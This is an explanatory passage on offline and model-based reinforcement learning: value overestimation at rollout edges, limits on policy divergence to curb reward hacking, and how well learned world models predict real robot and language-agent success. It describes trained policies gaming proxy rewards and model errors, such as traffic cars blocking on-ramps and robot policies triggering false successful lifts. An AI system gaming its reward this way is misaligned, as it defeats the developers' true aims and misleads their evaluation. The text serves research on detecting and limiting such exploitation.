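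An experiment tested this explanation in a small environment where an agent moves around a plane. The model was exact, the rollouts lasted 10 steps and the full task lasted 30. The value estimates grew without limit, and the final policy moved the agent towards an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of reward. The agent learned the task when the correct values were inserted at the edge-of-reach states alone, which were 0.4% of the states it sampled.

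On D4RL, Sims and colleagues examined the rewards the agent received inside the learned model. These rewards would have had to be around 10⁸ to explain the value estimates, but they stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true rewards. This is strong evidence that overestimated rewards in the model did not cause the value estimates to explode. It doesn't show that model errors are harmless elsewhere, and Sims and colleagues note that the models for these benchmarks are unusually accurate.

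RAVL trains several value networks and uses their lowest estimate in each update. The estimates are similar for states the networks have trained on but vary widely for edge-of-reach states, so the minimum is low where a value is untrained. MOPO's penalty may have worked for a similar reason. Model uncertainty tends to be high far from the data, which is also where edge-of-reach states lie, and Sims and colleagues found that the two kinds of penalty are correlated.

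This failure differs from the return gap in the earlier sections, because with perfect rewards and transitions Ĵ(π) equals J(π) for every policy. The agent predicts the wrong return because it uses a learned value for everything after the last simulated step instead of computing Ĵ in full. This error does not arise in a bandit, where γ = 0 removes the value estimate from the update.

### Long rollouts without a penalty

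If the end of the rollout causes the problem, another remedy is to lengthen the rollout. Ni and colleagues did this, as described earlier, and also rejected the idea that an agent should avoid whatever its logged data does not cover.

They illustrate the objection with a two-armed slot machine that allows 100 pulls. The log contains only pulls of the first arm, which pays 1 on half of its pulls. The ensemble members make similar predictions for this arm and widely different ones for the other, so a large enough penalty keeps the agent on the first arm, where it earns about 50. Suppose a different agent tries the second arm ten times and then keeps whichever arm seems better. This agent earns about 46 if the second arm pays 10% of the time and about 90 if it pays 90% of the time. Compared with staying on the first arm, it loses about 4 in the first case and gains about 40 in the second.

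Ni and colleagues' method, NEUBAY, treats each of 100 learned models as a possible version of the real environment and trains a policy with memory to do well on average across them. The policy can use its observations during a real episode to work out which version it is in and recover from a wrong guess. The developer has to allow this experimentation, and Ni and colleagues suggest bringing back the penalty where safety is critical.

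| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (robot hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (navigation) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The last two rows compare NEUBAY with the best model-based methods. Ni and colleagues describe the overall result as competitive, which is fair for the first row but not for the last. NEUBAY set records on seven individual datasets, and three of these records are statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 datasets with narrow coverage.

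Ablations of NEUBAY give clearer evidence about rollout length because they change one component at a time. NEUBAY ends a rollout when disagreement among its models exceeds the maximum found in the log. On D4RL locomotion, lowering this threshold to the 99.9th, 99th and 90th percentiles of disagreement in the log shortened rollouts and reduced the average score from 80.1 to 69.6, 45.1 and 22.5, respectively. In the runs that collapsed, the value estimates were far too high, as the edge-of-reach account predicts. Reducing the number of models from 100 to 20 lowered the score to 71.6, and reducing it to five lowered the score to 65.9.

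Long rollouts would be useless if the predictions diverged. In one test without layer normalisation, the predicted states began to grow explosively after about ten steps. Layer normalisation rescales the network's activations to a fixed size, which limits how far one prediction can move the state, so the distance travelled over H steps can grow at most in proportion to H. The predictions can still be inaccurate, so the method also needs the rule for ending rollouts. That rule adds a kind of caution by keeping the simulated trajectories near familiar states, although it doesn't reduce any reward.

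Adding a small explicit penalty made little difference on average, and a large one did harm. The effect varied widely between datasets, though, and on one hopper dataset a suitable penalty raised NEUBAY's score from 54.2 to 105.8. The best penalty differed from task to task, and an agent with only logged data has no sure way to find it. This problem affects the whole comparison, because Ni and colleagues, like the developers of the rival methods, tuned their settings for each dataset by measuring returns in the real environment.

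### When longer rollouts help

The results for MBPO and NEUBAY seem to conflict, but the machine example shows how both can be right. Suppose the agent simulates H steps in the model without breakdowns, then adds a learned value that exceeds the true value of a running machine by b. The total error in its predicted return is

(1 − γ^H) × 49.75 + γ^H × b

This is a weighted average of the model's own return gap, 49.75, and the error in the value estimate, b, so longer rollouts help only when b is greater than 49.75. If b is 10, the total error rises from 11.9 with 5 steps to 49.5 with 500. If b is 1,000, as it might be at an edge-of-reach state, the total error falls from 953 to 56.

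In its original setting, MBPO keeps collecting real data, so states once at the edge of its rollouts can become starting states, and their values can improve. With a fixed log, the set of starting states never grows. RAVL reduces b directly, so it can keep its rollouts short, while NEUBAY reduces both the weight on b and the model's own error.

A robot experiment from November 2026 also supports using longer rollouts. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* starts with a large pretrained model that turns camera images and an instruction into a sequence of 50 robot actions. A small second policy learns, inside a world model, to correct these actions five at a time. The researchers compared imagined rollouts of 10, 25 and 50 steps on LIBERO Long, a set of long manipulation tasks. Rollouts of 50 steps worked best, raising the success rate from 52.0%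 for the pretrained model alone to 71.2%.

This agent uses no value estimate beyond the end of a rollout, so it cannot exploit an untrained one there. It receives a reward only when a learned detector recognises success, and short rollouts often end before that. Longer rollouts let it learn from earlier stages of the task. However, training also penalises departures from the pretrained model's actions, so this is not evidence that long rollouts work without a constraint on the policy. A policy trained without either the pretrained model's actions or a penalty for departing from expert behaviour had a very low success rate.

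The same kind of policy also succeeded more often when trained in a more accurate world model. In the three world models described earlier, the accuracy of the predicted images after 100 steps was 15.5, 23.8 and 25.2 decibels (higher is better), and the policies trained in them succeeded 61.4%, 68.0% and 71.2% of the time. The researchers also tried rewarding the policy for progress, estimated by a network trained on a few expert demonstrations. This did worse than rewarding success alone, probably because the policy reached states where the network's estimates were unreliable. On a real two-armed robot, the full method beat the pretrained model on both tasks tested, putting pens into a holder and plugging in a charger, with 20 trials per task.

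### Limiting actions or limiting visits

Instead of estimating where a model is wrong, a developer can simply keep the new policy close to a trusted one. In an MDP there are two ways to do this, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared them in a setting where only the reward was wrong. Their agents trained in the true environment, so no transition error was involved, but they maximised a proxy reward. The return gap is then

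Ĵ(π) − J(π) = Σ d(s,a) [r̂(s,a) − r(s,a)]

The reward errors are weighted by the policy's true occupancy, so optimisation can still move the policy toward states where the proxy overestimates the reward. In one traffic simulator, the proxy was the average speed of all vehicles and the true aim was short commutes. Under the optimised policy, self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind them on the ramps waited indefinitely.

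The first limit penalises differences between the two policies' action probabilities in the states the new policy visits. The second penalises differences between the policies' occupancies. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs for each limit, at the best penalty strength. Both columns use the χ² measure described earlier.

| Environment | Trusted policy | No limit | Action limit | Occupancy limit | Trained on true reward |
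|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a limit, the optimised policy was worse than the trusted one in every environment. In the pandemic and insulin environments, the action limit kept the policy from becoming much worse than the trusted one but brought no real gain over it. An action limit based on KL divergence gave the same result. The occupancy limit improved on the trusted policy in all four environments, though in the pandemic environment it still did far worse than training on the true reward. A variant that compared only the states visited did better than the occupancy limit in the pandemic environment (−10.68) but much worse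 in traffic (−2.18).

The two limits are the same in the fifth environment, the chatbot experiment described earlier, because two policies in a bandit face the same contexts and can differ only in their actions. In an MDP, the policies can also visit states at different frequencies, so a small change in actions can lead to a large change in the states visited.

Suppose a trusted policy steps left or right with equal probability and a new policy steps right 60% of the time. The χ² divergence between their action probabilities is only 0.04 at every step. After 100 steps, the trusted policy is on average where it started, with a standard deviation of 10 positions, while the new policy is on average 20 positions to the right. The χ² divergence between their position distributions is by then 1.04^100 − 1, or about 49.5. Something similar happened with insulin dosing, where the proxy reward emphasised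 the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range.

The guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues proved for single replies also holds for MDPs if χ² compares occupancies. They proved that almost no limit on actions alone can give a similar guarantee. Occupancies are harder to work with because the ratio between them has no simple formula, so the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the two policies' states and actions and estimated the ratio from its output.

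Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that policies trained with the occupancy limit sometimes still visited states and actions that the trusted policy never reached, where the penalty should in theory be unlimited. The original method updated its classifier only a few times per round, so the classifier's estimates were poor. Using a better classifier in the same method greatly reduced these visits.

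They also proposed a new objective. Their agent maximises its return under the worst reward function that has a given correlation k with the proxy on the trusted policy's behaviour. If m is the improvement in proxy reward, with improvements again measured in standard deviations under the trusted policy, then

true improvement ≥ k m − √(1−k²) √(χ² − m²)

With k = 0.8, χ² = 1 and m = 1, this bound guarantees an improvement of 0.8, while the earlier bound guaranteed 0.5. Both guarantees require the new policy to visit only states and actions that the trusted policy also visits.

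In the experiments, the new method had better worst-case returns than the original occupancy limit and similar true returns. The better worst-case returns are unsurprising, since the new method optimises the worst case. The worst-case figures also exclude trajectories that reach states and actions the trusted policy never visited. Liu and colleagues report separately how often such visits occur. They detected none by any policy in the pandemic and insulin environments, but caution that the classifier may have missed them.

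The developer still has to choose k without knowing the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues set the strength of their penalty by checking the true reward, which would be impossible in a real application. Liu and colleagues instead chose the k that gave the best worst-case return, and their values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin dosing.

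## Predicted success compared with actual success for robots and language agents

Many robot tasks give a single reward at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure. J(π) is then the policy's real success rate, and Ĵ(π) is its success rate in the model. In 2026, several groups measured the return gap by running the same policy in the real environment and in the model, then subtracting one success rate from the other.

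Their world models take camera images and a series of motor commands and generate video of what the camera would record next. The video comes with no reward, so a person or another model has to decide whether it shows a success. The predicted success rate therefore contains errors in the video and errors in classifying it.

### Replaying commands or reacting to generated images

In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared six robot policies over the same 90 sessions, for 540 evaluations in total. For each evaluation, they gave their world model, HF-WM, the first camera image and the commands the policy had sent to the real robot. HF-WM generated a video of the result, and GPT-5 classified the video as a success or a failure. The predicted success rates differed from the real ones by 2.41 percentage points on average, and the correlation between the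 two rates across the six policies was 0.983.

The policy chose the replayed commands while receiving real images. If a real grasp missed, the policy may have reached for the object again, and the recorded commands would include that second attempt. The commands therefore contain some information about what really happened, and replay doesn't test how the model performs when the policy reacts to the model's mistakes. Replay is a reasonable way to check a model, but it saves no real trials because it requires a real run of the policy, whose outcome is already known.

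*DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also used replay, with 240 episodes from four policies on three tasks for two-armed robots. Human annotators classified the videos. The "actual" outcomes came from RoboTwin 2.0, a conventional physics simulator, so the experiment shows how well one simulator reproduces another without testing either against a real robot.

In the other design, the policy receives each generated image and chooses its next command from it. The actions can therefore diverge along with the states, and the success rate is a direct estimate of Ĵ(π). *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested three policies on four tasks this way. Its model also predicts the robot's joint positions, because the policies need them as input. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 policies, with 20 real trials and 50 simulated ones for each. *Persistent Robot World Models*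 (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) tested three policies on three tasks and measured how far the robot got through each task instead of whether it finished. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026) ran three policies on 17 tasks in several versions of a world model.

Letting the policy react to the generated images can make the gap between predicted and actual success larger or smaller. Suppose the model draws a cup two centimetres to the left of where it should be. Replayed commands will close the gripper on empty air, while a reacting policy may move to the cup in the image and pick it up. But if the images become too distorted to resemble anything in the policy's training data, the policy may act in ways it never would in reality.

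| Study | Commands | Source of actual outcomes | Points compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | replayed | real robots | 6 policies | 0.983 |
| Li and colleagues | replayed | physics simulator | 24 combinations of policy, task and setting | 0.964 |
| Wang and colleagues | reacting | real robots | 12 policy–task pairs | 0.95 |
| Yin and colleagues | reacting | real robots | 18 policies | 0.877 |
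| Bardhan and colleagues | reacting | real robots | 9 policy–task pairs | 0.822 |
| Scardecchia and Yang | reacting | real robots | 51 policy–task pairs | 0.49 to 0.62 |

The correlations in this table depend heavily on the test, so the table is not a reliable ranking of the models. Three of the groups used an earlier model, Ctrl-World, for comparison, and its correlation was 0.33 in the test by Wang and colleagues, 0.796 in the one by Bardhan and colleagues and 0.860 in the one by Li and colleagues. The three tests used different robots, tasks and policies, and only Li and colleagues replayed commands.

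The samples are also small. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.983 over six policies has a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 0.998, and one of 0.877 over 18 policies has an interval from 0.69 to 0.95. With nine points, the difference between 0.822 for Bardhan and colleagues' own model and 0.796 for Ctrl-World is almost no evidence that either model predicts better.

In a replay, each simulated episode has the same starting image and commands as a real one, so a lucky run counts toward both success rates. When the policy reacts, the real and simulated trials are separate samples. If the policy succeeds half the time, the standard error is 11 points for 20 real trials and 7 points for 50 simulated ones, so the two rates would typically differ by about 13 points even if the model were perfect. This sampling error must cause some of the scatter in the PlayWorld results, so their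 correlation of 0.877 probably understates the correlation that more trials would give.

### Missed grasps that become successful lifts

Most of these models overestimate how often the policies succeed. For example, a gripper closes beside an object, but the generated video shows the object rising with it. Yin and colleagues call this "hallucinated success" and found it to be the most common failure of the models they trained on human demonstrations. Bardhan and colleagues observed that both models they tested made the tasks easier for the policies.

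The usual explanation is the training data. People record demonstrations to teach robots how to do a task, so the recordings are mostly of successes. They contain thousands of examples of a gripper closing and lifting an object, but few of a gripper coming up empty. A model trained on them therefore has few examples of failure to learn from, much like the model of the machine whose log contained no breakdown.

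Tu and colleagues tested this on 100 successful and 100 failed robot runs. They recovered the commands from each generated video and compared them with the commands the model had received. For OSCAR, one of the strongest earlier models, the error was 0.445 on the successful runs and 0.712 on the failed ones. For HF-WM, which had extra training on altered commands, the error was 0.328 on the successful runs and 0.336 on the failed ones.

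In the 240 episodes of Li and colleagues, the policies succeeded 96 times and failed 144 times. Ctrl-World predicted success for 26 of the failures and failure for 13 of the successes. It therefore predicted 109 successes, overestimating the success rate by 5.4 percentage points. DreamTrue predicted success for 12 of the failures and failure for 11 of the successes, for a total of 97 predicted successes. These errors nearly cancelled, so its overall success rate was almost exactly right, although it was wrong about 23 episodes, nearly a tenth of the total. Its average error within the 24 combinations of policy, task and setting was 7.1 points, because fewer errors cancel in groups of ten episodes.

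We can write this as a formula. If a model turns a share h of failures into successes and a share m of successes into failures, a policy with a real success rate of x has a predicted rate of

h(1 − x) + (1 − m)x = h + (1 − h − m)x

Weak policies gain most from h, because they have the most failures to convert. The line that Wang and colleagues fitted to their results has this shape. In percentages, it is

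predicted = 10.53 + 0.82 × real

so a policy that really succeeds 20% of the time would score 27% in the model, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would score 84%. Read through the formula, the model turns about 11% of failures into successes and about 7% of successes into failures. This reading assumes that both shares are the same for every policy and task, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Li and colleagues' results don't fit the assumption well, since Ctrl-World's line there is steeper than its overall error rates would imply.

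If a shortage of failures causes the problem, adding failures should reduce it. Wang and colleagues replayed successful runs in a physics simulator with the arm shifted slightly to one side, and kept the replays in which it failed to pick up the object. These made up 10% of the data for the final stage of training. Without them, the fitted line was 18.41 + 0.76 × real, which gives a predicted success rate of 34% for the policy with a real success rate of 20%. Adding the failures raised the correlation only from 0.93 to 0.95, so the correlation alone does not show most of the improvement.

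To collect data on failures, Yin and colleagues ran a robot unsupervised for up to eight hours at a time. A vision-language model proposed small tasks, and a robot policy attempted them. The resulting 30 hours of data included many slips, collisions and missed grasps. Models trained on human data instead were less accurate at predicting how the 18 policies would perform. The least accurate was trained on data from people playing freely with the objects, which suggests that varied data is not enough if it doesn't resemble what policies do.

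Li and colleagues altered recorded commands so that the robot would miss, then had the model generate videos of the result instead of collecting new failures. They trained the model to avoid the defects that human annotators had learned to look for, such as an object floating without support. The share of videos with implausible interactions fell from 48% to 6%. This method carries some risk because a video can look physically plausible and still show the wrong outcome. The comparison with RoboTwin is useful because it checks the outcomes themselves.

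### Better images do not guarantee better evaluation

Before this extra training, DreamTrue reproduced recorded videos more accurately than the four rival models. Yet when the commands were altered, it produced implausible interactions six times as often as one of those rivals. Accuracy on recorded commands was therefore weak evidence of accuracy when the robot did something else.

Scardecchia and Yang found something similar when they changed how their model turns its internal predictions back into images. The change reduced image errors in every condition they tested, but the correlation with real success went from 0.51 to 0.49. Training the internal representation to be easier to predict over time raised the correlation to 0.57 or 0.62, depending on the method. This training made a much larger difference when they sped up the models by using two sampling steps per prediction instead of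 ten. The correlation was then between 0.15 and 0.21 for models without the training, and 0.51 and 0.67 for those with it. Speeding up a world model to run more trials may therefore make the trials less useful for predicting real success.

*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this question. It uses 324,000 short video segments from more than 100 teams in a public competition, joined into episodes of 20 to 30 segments. Annotators scored each episode from 0 to 3, mainly on whether it ended the way the real run had. Across the submitted models, this score had a correlation of 0.88 with a measure of whether objects keep their appearance, and of about −0.4 with two measures of visual stability. A model can do well on stability by generating a still image regardless of the robot's commands.

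Part of the correlation of 0.88 comes from the scoring system. An episode with the right outcome scores 3 if the video quality is high and 2 if it isn't, so visual quality is part of the score it is supposed to predict. The finding about long rollouts doesn't have this problem. Ma and colleagues measured image quality over 40 seconds and found that several general-purpose video models produced video that was convincing at first, but its objects and viewpoints later became inconsistent.

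They also trained a vision-language model to replace the annotators. It gave exactly the same score as people for 87.8% of videos and was within one level for 99.2%. They call this near-perfect agreement, which is too generous, because a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement and gives partial credit for near misses came to 0.73. An automatic classifier that is wrong in one direction can also hide a world model's error, for example by marking a video as a failure when the world model has wrongly turned a missed grasp into a lift. A close match between predicted and real success rates shows that the world model and classifier work in combination, but the match may not hold if either one changes.

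### What a high correlation leaves open

Correlation measures how closely points lie to a straight line, and it can be perfect whatever the slope or height of a rising line. Suppose four policies actually succeed 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, and a model predicts 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. The correlation is exactly 1 and the model ranks the policies correctly, but it overestimates their success rates by an average of 25 percentage points. A developer who wants the best of the four can rely on the model, but one who needs a policy that succeeds at least 75% of the time would wrongly approve the fourth, which succeeds only 70% of the time.

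A developer can partly correct the predictions using the fitted line. On the line that Wang and colleagues fitted, a prediction of 27% corresponds to a real rate of 20%. But finding the line requires real trials, and individual policies scatter around it. At a correlation of 0.95, the scatter is 31% of the standard deviation of the predicted rates. If that standard deviation is 30 percentage points, a typical policy lies about 9 points off the line.

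A high correlation between predicted and actual success doesn't guarantee that a model can rank similar policies, because the correlation depends on how much the policies differ. Suppose a model's predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The correlation will be about 0.95 if the real success rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, but only about 0.45 if they have a standard deviation of 5 points. Yin and colleagues built policies with a wide range of success rates by varying the amount and quality of their training data, which is a sensible way to test whether a model works at all. A developer choosing between two late versions of the same policy has a harder problem. With errors of 10 points, the model would rank a 70% policy above a 75% policy 36% of the time, but would almost never rank a 30% policy above a 70% one. The errors may cancel if the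 two versions fail in similar ways, as they often did for the simulated cheetah and walker, but the developer can't count on this.

To certify a policy, a developer needs to know its actual success rate, which usually has to be high. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time, but a learned model wrongly simulates half of its failures as successes. The predicted success rate is then 95%. With 10,000 simulated trials, the developer would know this figure to within about half a point, but it would still be 5 points too high, and the robot would fail twice as often as predicted. More simulated trials reduce the noise in Ĵ(π) but don't reduce this gap. In real trials, 59 successes without a failure would establish a success rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence.

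### Plans, opponents and users made of text

Replaying actions in the opposite direction, from the model to the real environment, is easy in text environments. *From Word to World* had an agent plan inside a language model that predicted the environment's replies, then replayed the agent's actions in the real environment. Consistency between the two was 96%, 91% and 92% in three structured text environments. It was 56% in an open-ended one, but anchoring the model in real observations raised it to nearly 100%.

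This is a more demanding test than replaying real commands in a model. An agent that plans in the model chooses its actions based on the model's predictions. If it relies on a door that exists only in the model, the replay in the real environment will fail at that door. In the robot replays, the policy chose its commands in the real world, so it could not rely on anything that existed only in the model.

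The 56% figure differs from the others because a model can learn the fixed rules of a game from transcripts, but not what an online shop has in stock today. Real observations supply that information. However, an agent that uses them is no longer working entirely in the model, so the figure of nearly 100% reflects a mixture of model and reality.

Feeding predictions back into a text model can lower its accuracy, as in the company simulation described earlier. In an October 2026 study of the board game Diplomacy, the model's forecasts at the fifth step were less accurate when made from its own predicted boards than when made from the true boards. Diplomacy is hard to predict because all players move at once, so the next board depends on orders the agent can't see.

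The same study varied the number of candidate actions that the agent compared before choosing one. With more candidates, the model's predicted gain rose but the realised gain did not. The optimizer's curse would produce this pattern if all the candidates were equally good, like the clinic's ten treatments. Moves in a real game are not equally good, so we can't conclude that the predicted gains were pure noise. But the extra search evidently found more overestimates than good moves.

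The user is the environment for a conversational assistant. Developers often test these assistants with a language model that plays the user, because real people are slow and expensive. A March 2026 comparison found that tasks were easier with these simulated users than with real people.

The effect is another transition error. Suppose an assistant has to refund an order and asks for the order number. The simulated user always gives the right number, but one real user in five gives a wrong one, which the assistant accepts. The rule for scoring a refund is correct in both settings, yet the assistant succeeds every time in simulation and only 80% of the time with real users. A second assistant that checks each number against the customer's name would do better with real users, but both assistants get a perfect score in simulation. The simulation therefore overestimates the first assistant's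 success rate and also fails to show that the second assistant is better.

### Why training can work where measurement fails

Some results seem to show the opposite. Qwen-AgentWorld and Simia-RL both found that language agents trained in simulated environments beat agents trained in real ones. Simia-RL's result is for OfficeBench, a benchmark of office tasks.

These results are consistent with the inflated success rates because the experiments compare the true returns of two finished agents, without using the simulator's estimate of its agent's return. Even if Ĵ were far too high for every policy, training in the simulator could still produce the agent with the higher J.

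Training depends on differences in predicted return between policies, so overestimating them all by the same amount does no harm, as with the two overrated headlines. Simulated practice takes few resources, can start from any situation and can include situations that the real environment seldom produces. Whether these advantages outweigh its errors depends on how much practice the agent trained in the real environment gets. With unlimited real episodes on the same tasks, we would expect that agent to catch up, because its training contains no transition error.

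Bardhan and colleagues used two learned models both to evaluate robot policies and to generate training data. Both models had made tasks too easy in the evaluations. For training, the researchers fine-tuned a policy on 50 simulated runs of picking up one of four blocks, then tested it on a real robot with five trials per block. Average progress through the task rose from 0.350 before fine-tuning to 0.558 with runs from Ctrl-World and 0.667 with runs from their own model. With 20 trials per policy, the difference between the two models may be partly luck, but training on runs from either model did better than no simulated training.

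However, inflated predictions can spoil training when they raise the predicted success of bad behaviour more than that of good behaviour. Hallucinated success does this, because only failures can become false successes. Suppose a careful grasp succeeds 80% of the time and a hurried one 40%. If the model adds 10 points to each, the careful grasp keeps its 40-point lead. If the model instead turns 90% of missed grasps into lifts, the predicted rates are 98% and 94%, and the lead shrinks to 4 points. A speed bonus worth 5 points is then enough for the agent to learn to hurry.

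Yin and colleagues started with a policy trained on fewer than ten demonstrations and trained it further with reinforcement learning inside a world model. When the world model had learned from the robot's own play, this training raised real success by up to 65%. The policy also learned to recover from bad positions, for instance by scooping up an object. In a world model trained only on demonstrations, the policy exploited failures that the model did not recognise, and its real success rate fell.

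### Policies that were not trained against the model

In most of these comparisons, though not in the last experiment, the policies had learned from demonstrations and were fully trained before being tested in the world model. Tu and colleagues, for example, took theirs from a public leaderboard. Such training doesn't favour behaviour that the model overrates, so the comparisons show how accurately a world model predicts the success of policies that weren't trained inside it. The gap between predicted and actual success can be much larger for a policy trained inside the model, as the experiments on optimisation showed.

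Such a policy could also lie far from the fitted line. In the model trained on demonstrations, a policy that has learned to brush past objects and trigger false lifts might have a predicted success rate near 100% and a real one near zero. A correlation measured on 18 ordinary policies cannot reveal this error, because none of them behaves that way. Adding more policies of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval but would not make the error easier to detect.

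Using the model lightly seems fairly safe. Tu and colleagues had a policy propose four short command sequences at each decision. HF-WM predicted the result of each, and the policy carried out the one that a separate scoring model preferred. Success rose from 27.8% to 30.0% over 90 tasks, again in a physics simulator. Choosing among only four sequences limits the effect of prediction errors on the choice, and the policy received a new observation before each decision. But the gain was small, even though HF-WM had closely tracked the success rates of whole policies.

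To measure how quickly the gap grows under stronger optimisation, researchers would have to compare a policy's predicted and real success at several points during its training in the model. The Diplomacy study came closest to this for a language agent, by increasing the number of candidates and recording both the predicted and the real gains. For robots, each measurement needs its own set of real trials, which the model is mainly built to avoid.
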